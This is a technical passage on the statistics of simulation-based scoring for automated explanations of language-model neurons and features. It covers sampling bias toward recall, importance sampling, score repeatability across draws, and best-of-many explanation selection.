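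| Active tokens in each top excerpt | Share of test tokens active | $r$ with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.87 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 0.96 |
| 64 | 50% | 0.99 |

Even the score in the top row is far above the 0.10 that the simulator would get on a large sample of random text if the unit fires on one token in 10,000.

In practice, false alarms are usually concentrated on tokens that fit the explanation but don't meet some other condition for the unit to fire, such as a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't" or "won't". In the earlier example, the feature fires on 20 occurrences of "stop" in 100,000 tokens and doesn't fire on 20 others. A random sample of 320 tokens has a 94% chance of containing none of those other 20. In that case, unless one of them appears in the top excerpts, the explanation "stop" gets a perfect score, although half of its predictions on ordinary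 text are wrong.

Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Only a random excerpt containing "2001" would expose the error. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, a sample of five random excerpts has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each unit, they drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated it most strongly and 25 at random. They then applied their extra-labels test, which doubles the number of inputs that a correct explanation marks as positive.

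| Test inputs | Score fell, real units | Score fell, idealised units |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 99.92% | 100% |
| Top-and-random sample | 60.26% | 43.64% |

Simple arithmetic explains the 43.64%. An idealised unit fires on exactly the inputs that its explanation marks, so the added labels can't fall on its strongest inputs. They can lower the score only if at least one falls on a random input. At a firing rate of $p$, the test adds a label to each random input with probability $p$, so the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs gets a label is $1-(1-p)^{25}$.

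| Firing rate | Chance of an added label among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The average of these five chances is 43.6%, almost exactly the published figure. So for idealised units, correlation fails the test only because 25 random inputs rarely include a false alarm. When they do include one, the score falls as it should.

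Top-and-random sampling also made correlation worse at picking out the right explanation for units with known concepts. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.8765, the highest of the 17 metrics compared, to 0.6606, the third lowest. Using only 50 inputs probably caused some of the fall, but 50 random inputs would have been even worse for rare concepts, since most such samples would contain no firings.

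### Where the bias toward recall comes from

EleutherAI calls simulation scoring "biased toward recall" because a simulator that marks "stop" in every context could still get a high correlation. On whole datasets, though, the correlation fell almost every time Oikarinen and colleagues added false positives. A small change to the formula for precision and recall shows that the claim and the result are both correct for their respective tests.

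Suppose a test includes $w$ times as many firings, relative to inactive tokens, as ordinary text. The explanation still predicts the same share of the firings, so its recall doesn't change. But each false alarm now stands beside $w$ times as many correct predictions. If the precision on ordinary text is $P$, the precision on the test is

$$P_{test} = \frac{wP}{wP + 1 - P}.$$

As $w$ grows, precision approaches 1 for any explanation that is right at least some of the time. As long as firings are a small part of the test, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so it approaches the square root of recall.

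The two faulty explanations of the "stop" feature scored the same on ordinary text. The next table shows how their scores change as the share of firings in the test increases, assuming that firings and false alarms occur in exactly the expected proportions.

| Test text | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Firings 10 times as common | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Firings 100 times as common | 0.99 | 0.70 |
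| Half of the tokens are firings | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Every row uses the same correlation formula, and only the test text differs. EleutherAI's criticism therefore applies to top-and-random sampling but not to correlation on a large random sample. EleutherAI's own alternatives have a similar weakness. In the method it calls detection, a language model reads short passages and judges which ones activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI draws 50 activating passages and 20 random ones that don't activate it. It acknowledges that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision.

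The bias toward recall applies only to the unit's strongest firings. If half of the test text comes from the very top of the activation range, an explanation can miss most of the weaker firings without lowering its score much. OpenAI's summary is accurate on this point, because it explains a score of 0.8 only in terms of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

### High scores under a different test

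Huang and colleagues tested such explanations on text chosen in a different way. They drew their 300 neurons from about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. The average F1 score was zero when they paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about when the neurons are active.

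The precision of 0.64 fits the account above. GPT-3.5 wrote test sentences to fit each explanation, so the test didn't rely on chance to include possible false alarms. Half of the sentences for the "2000 and 2001" explanation should contain "2001", so the error is almost certain to show.

Top-and-random sampling does penalise an explanation for missing strong firings, so the low recall must have another cause. The most likely one is that the audit also counted weak firings, whereas half of the original test came from excerpts near the neuron's maximum. The explainer had also seen only top excerpts, and EleutherAI found that explanations written from top examples are narrow and miss behaviour elsewhere in the activation range. Testing on other top excerpts is unlikely to reveal these omissions.

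Setting the threshold at zero seems to account for little of the gap. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each explanation, which could in effect set a better threshold for the neuron's activation, and the F1 score only rose from 0.56 to 0.60.

Among these neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is harder to detect over such a narrow range, so the low correlation is only limited evidence against one. It does suggest that a researcher can't identify the most faithful explanations in this group by picking the ones with the highest simulation scores.

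Precision in this audit also differs from precision on ordinary text. If an explanation covers one common word that activates the neuron and nine rare ones that don't, most of its predictions on ordinary text will be right, but it will do badly on a list of those ten words. The audit is a good test of whether an explanation is true as worded, but it doesn't reliably show how often someone using the explanation on ordinary text would be wrong.

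### Differences between excerpts and within them

Top-and-random sampling also creates a large difference between strong excerpts and random ones, regardless of precision or recall. This makes it easier to get a high pooled score just by recognising the strong ones.

To separate this from the ability to pick out the right tokens, compute the average activation in each excerpt. The variance of the activations over all the tokens is then the variance of the excerpt averages plus the average variance within excerpts, if the excerpts are equally long. The covariance between true and simulated activations splits in the same way. Let $B_a$ be the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and $B_s$ the same share for the simulated activations. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

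$$r = r_b\sqrt{B_aB_s} + r_w\sqrt{(1-B_a)(1-B_s)}.$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and simulated excerpt averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's own average from both series.

Suppose a unit's activation averages 6 in five top excerpts and 0 in five random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within every excerpt. The variance between excerpts is 9 and the variance within them is 4, so $B_a = 9/13 \approx 0.69$. A simulator that predicts 10 throughout the top excerpts and 0 throughout the random ones has $r_b = 1$ and $B_s = 1$, and scores $\sqrt{0.69} \approx 0.83$. A second simulator follows the activations within each excerpt fairly well, with $r_w = 0.6$, but predicts the same average for every excerpt, and scores 0.33. On the top excerpts alone, the second simulator would score 0.6, and the first would have no defined score because its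 predictions would be constant.

The 2023 sparse coding experiment mentioned earlier had this problem with Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The researchers compared learned sparse features in the model's residual stream with several baselines, including the stream's original dimensions. On the pooled top-and-random test, the learned features scored no higher on average than the original dimensions. When the researchers scored top and random excerpts separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both.

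The original dimensions did well on the pooled test because some stayed highly active throughout an excerpt. One kind was active in text made up largely of numbers, so an explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those excerpts from random ones. This contrast, which the sampling had created, raised the pooled score even though the explanation accounted for almost none of the variation from token to token.

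The researchers' method of choosing top excerpts probably made the contrast larger. They took the excerpts with the highest average activation, which favours units that stay active across many tokens. According to Lee and colleagues, Bills's team took the excerpts with the highest activation on a single token, and the activations around that token could all be zero.

For a unit that fires on isolated tokens, recognising the right excerpts earns very little. Suppose the unit fires with equal strength on a share $q$ of the tokens in the top excerpts and never in the random ones. A simulator that predicts 1 throughout the top excerpts and 0 elsewhere scores

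$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}.$$

This is 0.09 if the unit fires on one token in 64, 0.58 if it fires on half of them and 0.90 if it fires on nine-tenths. So the same pooled score can mean different things for a feature that fires on the word "stop" and a feature that is active throughout legal documents. For the legal feature, an explanation may only need to identify the right documents.

The choice of random excerpts also affects the score. In the sparse-coding experiment, each random excerpt had to contain some variation in the unit's activation. This rule excludes excerpts with nothing to predict, but for a feature that is usually inactive, it also limits the "random" excerpts to ones where the feature is active. These may resemble the top excerpts, and the researchers suggested that this made the two groups harder to tell apart and lowered the pooled scores of sparse features.

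### Pooling tokens or averaging excerpts

A researcher who wants to ignore differences between excerpts could compute a correlation for each excerpt and average the results. Since each correlation ignores scale and offset, this also corrects for a simulator that uses its scale differently in different excerpts. But it creates a worse problem with excerpts where the neuron is silent.

The table compares three simulators on a unit that fires once in each of five top excerpts of 64 tokens and never in five random ones. All predictions are 0 or 1. The last column gives $r_w$, which is computed by subtracting each excerpt's average from both series before pooling the tokens.

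| Simulator | Pooled | Average of defined correlations | Average with undefined as zero | Pooled after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every firing and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Also predicts one false firing in each random excerpt | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Predicts 1 throughout the top excerpts and 0 elsewhere | 0.09 | Undefined | 0 | Undefined |

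Averaging by excerpt gives the first two simulators the same score. The unit's activation never varies within the random excerpts, so the correlation there is undefined whether the simulator correctly predicts no activation or raises a false alarm. Dropping these correlations discards all the evidence about false alarms from the random half of the test. Counting them as zero lowers a perfect simulator's score as much as that of a simulator that is wrong in every random excerpt.

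Averaging also weights each excerpt equally, so an excerpt in which a neuron's activation varies between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one in which it reaches 10. For units with background activity, the average may depend mainly on small fluctuations that the explanation doesn't cover.

Subtracting the excerpt averages before pooling avoids both problems. Silent excerpts stay in the calculation, where a false alarm still adds to the variance of the predictions, and excerpts with strong firings still have the most influence. But this version ignores whether the simulator identifies the right excerpts. Reporting both this and the ordinary pooled correlation would show how much of a score comes from identifying excerpts and how much from identifying tokens. Separate scores for the top and random halves, as in the sparse-coding experiment, help similarly, but the random-half score is often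 undefined for a rare feature.

### Sampling across the activation range

Bricken and colleagues objected that a test made of top and random excerpts mostly measures whether a simulator can tell a sparse feature's large activations from zero. They wanted to test the weaker activations as well. They divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into evenly spaced intervals and drew examples from all of them. Claude then predicted activations for 60 examples of nine tokens each:

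| Source of examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Top activation interval | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 |
| Random text | 10 |
| The most activating tokens, in other contexts | 20 |

The last group helps catch explanations that are too broad. For a feature that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, it consists of "the" in other kinds of text. In the earlier case, such examples would almost certainly show that the explanation "stop" is too broad. Suppose each of the 30 examples from the intervals contains one equally strong firing, each of the 20 out-of-context examples contains a "stop" that the feature ignores, and the random text contains neither. The explanation "stop" then has a correlation of 0.76, compared with 1.00 on most top-and-random tests. "Stop after don't", which catches half of the firings, gets 0.70. This test penalises explanations that are too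 broad and too narrow to a similar degree, as a large random sample would, but uses only 540 tokens.

However, the balance depends on the test's design. With five out-of-context examples instead of 20, "stop" would score about 0.92. The score therefore doesn't estimate the correlation on ordinary text, and it isn't comparable with scores from tests with a different proportion of out-of-context examples.

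In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues try to correct for this by reweighting. Each token from random text gets a weight of 1. Each example from an activation interval gets a weight of

$$\text{feature density} \times \text{interval probability}.$$

The feature density is the share of tokens in a large text sample on which the feature fires, and the interval probability is the share of those firings that fall within the interval. A weighted correlation, in this case Spearman, then makes firings count about as much as they would in ordinary text.

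They also explain that this works badly because their features typically have densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight goes to the random examples. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, no token outside the random examples can have a weight above 0.0001. There are 90 random tokens and 450 others, so the random tokens have at least 99.95% of the total weight, and the feature almost never fires on them.

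Reweighting corrects the proportions of the test but can't add false alarms that the sample missed, so the reweighted score depends heavily on whether one falls on those 90 tokens. Suppose a simulator catches every firing of this feature and also raises a false alarm on one inactive token in 10,000. Half of its predicted firings are wrong, so its Pearson correlation on a very large random sample would be 0.71. In 99% of tests, the 90 random tokens contain no false alarm and the reweighted correlation is about 1. In the other 1%, they contain one, and with weights that match the true firing rate, the correlation falls to about 0.09.

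For the same reason, the reweighted score can favour explanations that are too narrow, which Bricken and colleagues list as a drawback. An explanation that misses half of the firings but has no false alarms reliably scores about 0.71, while a false alarm on a single token can bring a broader explanation's score close to zero.

Two details of the weights make the problem worse. Taken literally, the formula doesn't account for how many tokens came from each group. With 90 random tokens and two firing tokens from an interval, the weight of each firing token should be about 45 times larger. The out-of-context examples also get the same weight as the top interval, even though "the" outside machine learning is far more common than the feature's strongest firings for "the" within it. As a result, the examples that best reveal an overly broad explanation have almost no influence on the corrected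 score.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that reweighting lowered neurons' scores less than features' scores because neurons are active on more of the random examples, so those examples test an explanation both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. If so, the reweighted comparison partly measures how informative 90 tokens are for each kind of unit, and isn't a fair comparison of how well people or models can explain neurons and features.

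### Importance sampling

A better approach is to choose the test inputs with the eventual correction in mind. In their crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues start from the fact that the correlation is an average over all inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept label for input $x$. Uniform sampling draws each of $n$ inputs with probability $p(x) = 1/n$ (here $p$ is not the firing rate). A researcher can draw them with any other probabilities $q(x)$ and still estimate the same average by giving each sampled input the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

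$$r \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of sampled inputs. An input that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much when it does. The only requirement is that every input that contributes to the average has some chance of selection.

The estimate varies least from sample to sample if $q(x)$ is proportional to $|h(x)|$. Since $h$ depends on labels that people have yet to provide, SigLIP's guesses stand in for them. The published version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng's *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), mixes the resulting probabilities with uniform ones:

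$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{SigLIP}(x) + 0.2\,p(x).$$

The uniform part limits the effect of SigLIP's mistakes. It gives every input at least a fifth of its usual chance of selection, so no weight can be larger than 5. Without it, an image that SigLIP wrongly scored low could have a tiny chance of selection and a weight so large that this one image dominated the estimate.

The published version reports that this takes about a thirteenth as many inputs as uniform sampling, compared with a thirtieth in the 2025 version. The published study also combines several raters' judgements in a way that allows for their errors, and it now estimates their error rate at about 23% instead of 13%. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Each pair needed 180 images with three raters per image.

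The best explanation methods reached average correlations of only about 0.2. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weak results of two recent methods based on language models partly to their focus on highly activating images, which leads to overly specific explanations. Testing on those images alone would not have revealed this problem.

The same approach could work for language models. Recording a unit's true activations over a large corpus takes few resources, while simulation takes many, as human labelling does in the image study. A small simulator could take SigLIP's place. Without one, a researcher could sample in proportion to the square of the standardised activation plus a small constant. This method resembles top-and-random sampling with the right weights added. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling from activations alone was less accurate than using SigLIP but much more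 accurate than uniform sampling.

A calculation for an idealised sparse feature suggests that the savings may not carry over fully, though. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 50 of 50,000 inputs, and its explanation fits those 50 and 50 others. The true correlation is 0.71. Even if the cheap model guesses every label correctly, $|h|$ is about 1,000 times larger for each correct prediction than for each false alarm, so the guided part of the sample consists almost entirely of correct predictions. A sample of 180 inputs would contain about 144 correct predictions but, on average, only 0.18 false alarms, the same number as a uniform sample of 180. About five samples in six would contain no false alarms and give an estimate close to 1.

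The choice of $q$ is optimal only if the researcher knows the mean and standard deviation of the labels. In practice, the researcher has to estimate both from the same sample, and false alarms lower the correlation mainly by increasing that standard deviation. The problem should be milder for the image neurons in the study if their activations vary over many inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* checked its estimates against known labels for ten of these neurons. A sparse autoencoder feature is much closer to the idealised case.

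One remedy would be to reserve part of the sample for inputs that the cheap model rates as fitting the explanation, whether or not the unit is active on them. EleutherAI has tried a related method of finding likely false alarms, taking counterexamples from text that activates similar features. For a "stop" feature, these might well include features for "stop" in other contexts. The reserved inputs would also need the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Otherwise the test would exaggerate how often an explanation causes false alarms, much as an unweighted top-and-random test exaggerates how often it is right.

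## How much a score depends on the draw

Two researchers who follow the same sampling rule but draw different excerpts from the same corpus can get quite different scores for the same explanation. For a unit that rarely fires, this can happen even if both tests contain thousands of tokens, because the correlation depends almost entirely on a few active tokens.

### Why 1,000 tokens can be worth only 20

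In the 1,000-token test with ten equally strong firings, a simulator that predicts every activation perfectly scores 1. Either one false alarm or one missed firing lowers the score to 0.95. With unequal firings, a single token can matter far more. If nine firings have strength 1 and the tenth has strength 10, missing one of the weak firings gives a score of 0.995, while missing the strong one gives 0.28, provided the simulator predicts all the other activations correctly.

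The textbook standard error of a correlation, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

*A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* recommends $\sqrt{n-3}$ in the denominator of the standard error, which makes no practical difference at 1,000 tokens. For a correlation of 0.71, the standard error is 0.016 with either denominator, so about 95% of tests should give scores between 0.68 and 0.74.

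The real spread in scores is much wider. Suppose an explanation covers half of a unit's firings and causes no false alarms, so it would score 0.71 on a very large sample. In a test with ten firings, the number it covers varies like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. In about a third of such tests, it covers either three or fewer, scoring 0.55 or less, or seven or more, scoring 0.84 or more.

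For this kind of explanation, the correlation is roughly the square root of recall. If the test contains $K$ independent firings, recall has a standard error of $\sqrt{r^2(1-r^2)/K}$, and taking the square root turns this into

$$\text{standard error of } r \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{K}}.$$

With ten firings and $r = 0.71$, the standard error is 0.11, seven times the textbook value. Its formula doesn't include the number of tokens. For the textbook formula to give the same standard error, $n$ must be $4K(1-r^2)$, which is 20. Adding 99,000 tokens on which the unit is silent and the simulator correctly predicts nothing would shrink the textbook error to 0.0016 and leave the actual error unchanged.

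The textbook formula fails here because it assumes that the two series follow a joint normal distribution. In normal data, values ten standard deviations from the average practically never occur, but in this test every firing is that far out. *Robust Correlation Analyses* found in simulations that outliers could make Pearson correlations grossly overestimate or underestimate the true value, depending on where the outliers lay. It recommends methods that remove outliers or give them less weight. Those methods would defeat the purpose of a simulation test, because the outliers are the firings that the explanation is supposed to predict.

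The formula also assumes that the tokens are independent. Suppose the ten firings come from two legal documents, five from each, and the simulator recognises either all or none of the firings in a document. The score can then only be 1, 0.71 or undefined, and the test is about as informative as two coin tosses. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of separate occasions on which the unit fires than to the number of active tokens.

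A researcher can get a more realistic margin of error by resampling whole excerpts with replacement, recomputing the correlation each time and measuring the spread. This doesn't work for a perfect score, because every resample that contains a firing also scores 1. The textbook standard error is zero there too. But an explanation with a true recall of only 0.74, which would mean a correlation of 0.86, still has a 5% chance of catching ten firings out of ten.

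### Repeating the evaluation with one choice changed

The most direct evidence on repeatability comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who reran evaluations of the same features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Each corpus contained 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens.

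They varied four things:

- The corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection that was also the autoencoders' training data), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- For each of five draws, they picked ten sequences at random from the 100 that activated a feature most, and had the explainer write a new explanation.
- The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- They also scored three paraphrases of each explanation on the same sequences as the original.

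To measure repeatability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores across repetitions. The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and about 0 if two scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

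The table gives their simulation results. The last two columns compare the ten highest-scoring features under one condition with the ten highest under another. Each value in these columns is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance, so 1 means no more overlap than expected by chance.

| What varied | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Top-ten overlap, Pythia | Top-ten overlap, Apertus |
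|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.435 | 12.15 | 6.07 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 | 0.930 | 28.22 | 43.76 |

Paraphrasing the explanations hardly changed the scores, so the simulator was responding to their meaning. But a feature's score on one draw or corpus barely predicted its score on another. Two top-ten lists chosen at random from about 240 features would share fewer than one feature on average.

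The average score for Pythia stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across the four corpora, even though the list of top features changed almost completely. Some of that change could be legitimate, since a feature may be easier to describe on Wikipedia than on code. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the instability persists between the Pile and C4, which are fairly similar.

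The three other metrics were also unreliable across draws. Detection, EleutherAI's passage-level test, had ICCs of 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus. Fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit the explanation, had the highest ICCs, 0.349 and 0.162, but was the only metric with poor reliability across paraphrases. Purity, which tests whether a feature's highest activations fall on texts that express the concept, had ICCs slightly below zero.

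Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% according to the paper's text, but 50% according to its appendix table (confidence interval 46% to 54%). The draw is the largest source in either case. The type of sparse autoencoder, which such scores are often meant to compare, contributed only 2% in that table. The shares for the draw, corpus, explainer, paraphrase and autoencoder add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out differences between features.

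### A shift shared by all features

The average scores for the five draws are strange.

| Draw | Average score, Pythia | Average score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The average score over the 239 Pythia features varied by more than 0.6 from draw to draw, and the draws ranked in the same order in both models. Scores within a draw had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so if each feature's excerpts were an independent random sample, the average should vary by only about 0.02. Something about each draw must have affected all the features together. The random seed may have been the same for every feature, so that each draw took the same positions in every feature's list of top sequences, perhaps even in the same order.

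This complicates the paper's most striking example, a feature whose five explanations describe algebraic equations in nearly the same words but scored 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Subtracting each draw's average leaves 0.05, 0.46, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.05, so only the second score is unusual for its draw.

A shift shared by all features also affects the ICC, because the version used for draws counts that shift as disagreement within each feature. This can push the estimate below zero. A rough correction, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both values are still very low, and the top-ten overlap, which a shared shift can't affect, was no better than chance. The conclusion that rankings from one draw don't carry over to another therefore holds for this procedure. But the shared shift probably accounts for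 much of the large share of variance attributed to the draw, and a different sampling procedure might avoid that shift.

### One prediction per text or one per token

Whether these results apply to ordinary simulation scores depends on what the simulator predicted. The paper defines simulation as predicting the activation at each token position, as in the original method, but the prompt in its appendix has the simulator give each of several texts a single number from 0 to 10. If van der Ben and colleagues used that prompt, each score is a correlation over a handful of texts.

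Scores based on so few texts would be noisy. If an explanation's true correlation were zero, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about 0.33 with ten texts and 0.23 with 20. The observed standard deviation across features was between 0.21 and 0.35 within each draw. Most of the differences between features could therefore be sampling noise, which would explain why they didn't repeat across draws.

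Token-by-token scores seem to be more repeatable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* used real token-level simulation on 49 features from GPT-2 small, with two sets of test text. One had ten 64-token windows for most features, and the other had 25 snippets, mostly of 17 tokens. By splitting each set in half, the paper estimated that the scores were reliable enough for feature rankings to agree at up to 0.925 and 0.888, respectively. Two runs of its simulator, Jev, on identical inputs correlated at 0.997 and 0.995.

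The split halves shared one explanation, whereas van der Ben and colleagues used a new one for each draw, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that their near-zero ICCs shouldn't be assumed to apply to token-level scores.

Comparing explanations of the same feature was harder. Most of the 49 features had two candidate explanations, and the best explanation differed between the two halves of a test set for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other, compared with about 52% expected from guessing. A test can rank features quite reliably and still be poor at choosing between explanations of one feature, probably because two explanations of the same feature usually differ less than two features do.

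### The expected error with human raters

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated sampling error before paying for their crowd-sourced study of image neurons. They compared estimates from small samples with the correlation over the whole dataset, using neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". They measured the relative correlation error, which is the average size of the error divided by the true correlation.

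The published version of the study, with 180 images and three raters per image, gives an expected relative error of about 25% from the ratings alone and about 20% with SigLIP's estimates added. For a true correlation of 0.2, typical of the better methods in that study, these are errors of 0.05 and 0.04. The 2025 version gave expected errors of only 16% and 12%, even though it had half as many images and two raters per image. The published version's higher estimate of the raters' error rate probably explains much of the increase, so the margin of error is itself rather uncertain.

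These figures already include the benefit of importance sampling. In a simulated study of 2,048 neurons with 180 images each, the average relative error, calculated from the published results, was about 55% with uniform sampling and 18% with importance sampling.

### One unit or an average over many

The number of firings indicates the precision of a single unit's score better than the number of tokens does. The next table applies the earlier formula to an explanation with a true correlation of 0.71, no false alarms and independent firings of equal strength.

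| Firings in the test | Standard error of $r$ | Random tokens needed at a firing rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 200,000 |

With ten firings, a score of 0.71 is good evidence that the explanation isn't worthless, but we can't tell from it whether the true correlation is closer to 0.55 or 0.85. A top-and-random test needs less text to get the same number of firings, though five top excerpts may contain only five firings.

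Averaging results over new draws also helps, but it can take many draws. If one draw has a reliability of 0.12, the corrected figure for Pythia, the average needs about 20 draws to reach 0.75. With the corrected figure for Apertus, it needs about 70.

An average over many units is much more precise than a single score, as long as the units' errors are independent. If each of 400 scores has a standard error of 0.11, the sampling error in their average is about 0.006. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compared Jev with GPT-4 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160, a difference of 0.037 with an uncertainty of 0.006. A pilot with 40 neurons had found a difference of 0.025 that could easily have been chance. Even with the clearer average difference, Jev scored higher on only 256 of the 400 neurons, so the result for any one neuron is weak evidence of which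 simulator is better on average.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the units share. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, someone who ran only draw 2 would have reported an average of 0.522 for Pythia, with a deceptively small standard error, while draw 4 alone would have given −0.124. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the number of draws and at least one measure of stability. The average for each draw is also worth reporting, because it would make a shared shift obvious.

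Small differences between averages can also change when researchers repeat a study. Both versions of the crowd-sourced study compared five explanation methods on 100 randomly selected neurons from each of two image models. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, ranked first in both, followed by CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to concepts using CLIP. In the 2025 version, the other three averaged between 0.120 and 0.125. MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, ranked third in that version and last in the published one.

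## What is favoured when explanations are chosen by correlation

Researchers use the simulation score to produce explanations as well as to grade them. They generate many explanations and keep the one that scores highest, revise an explanation until its score stops rising, and train new explainers on the highest-scoring ones. Any bias in the score therefore affects which explanations people read. Correlation gives more weight to a unit's strongest activations, so if a unit responds strongly to one kind of text and weakly to a more common kind, the chosen explanation may not mention the common kind.

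### Keeping the best of 25 explanations

The largest example of selection comes from Transluce, an interpretability research organisation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They sampled 25 candidate descriptions for each, varying the prompt to make them differ. They scored every candidate on 25 held-out excerpts, 20 from the neuron's strongest and five chosen at random, and kept the one with the highest pooled correlation.

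An example from the model's last layer shows why it helps to compare several candidate explanations. One candidate, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, about tokens with certain capital letters, scored 0.28. A plain list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The explainer produced all three for the same neuron, so a single attempt could easily have given one of the low-scoring descriptions.

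As the number of candidates grew, the average score of the best one rose quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

Some of the gain from selection is luck, because the winner is likely to be a candidate that the test text happened to suit. If 25 equally good explanations had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.11, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.22 better than it was. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the candidates are scored on the same excerpts. Choi and colleagues rescored the winners for 100 neurons on fresh excerpts and found an average difference of only 0.04. Selecting the highest-scoring units is riskier, as shown by van der Ben and colleagues' top-ten lists, which overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

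Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model would have needed about 150 samples to match what the fine-tuned model achieved with 50. They used the fine-tuned model to generate the full set of descriptions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a sample of them, which improved the scores slightly more.

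The simulator was trained in a similar way. Its first version learned to predict real activations from randomly chosen candidate descriptions. That version then picked the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and the final simulator was trained on those. The final simulator needs much less compute to run than a large prompted model, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it could learn patterns linking descriptions to activations that people would not recognise. An explainer trained on its choices could then learn to write descriptions that the simulator can use but people can't understand.

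A comparison with human descriptions provides some reassurance. One of the authors, who had scored highest of four experts, described 100 neurons and could revise each description using the simulator's score. On fresh text, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. With an ordinary prompted simulator instead of the specially trained one, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions kept most of their lead, although much of their 0.61 came from the specially trained simulator. The comparison was uneven, because the expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the explainer wrote 25.

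A second measure that doesn't involve a simulator would give some protection against such a code. For trained explainers, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports both simulation scores and a language model's judgement of how closely each explanation matches a reference description.

### Revising an explanation

Bills and colleagues found they could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, running them through the model, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation using the resulting activations. This is a good way to correct explanations that are too broad. For the "don't stop" neuron, GPT-4 might suggest a sentence with "stop" in another context. If the neuron did not activate, that would show that the explanation needed a condition.

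In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues give the reviser, GPT-4o, scores instead of counterexamples. It receives the earlier explanations ranked by correlation and writes eight new candidates. The highest-scoring one is kept, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. This raised average scores by 0.047 to 0.102 across twelve layers in three models.

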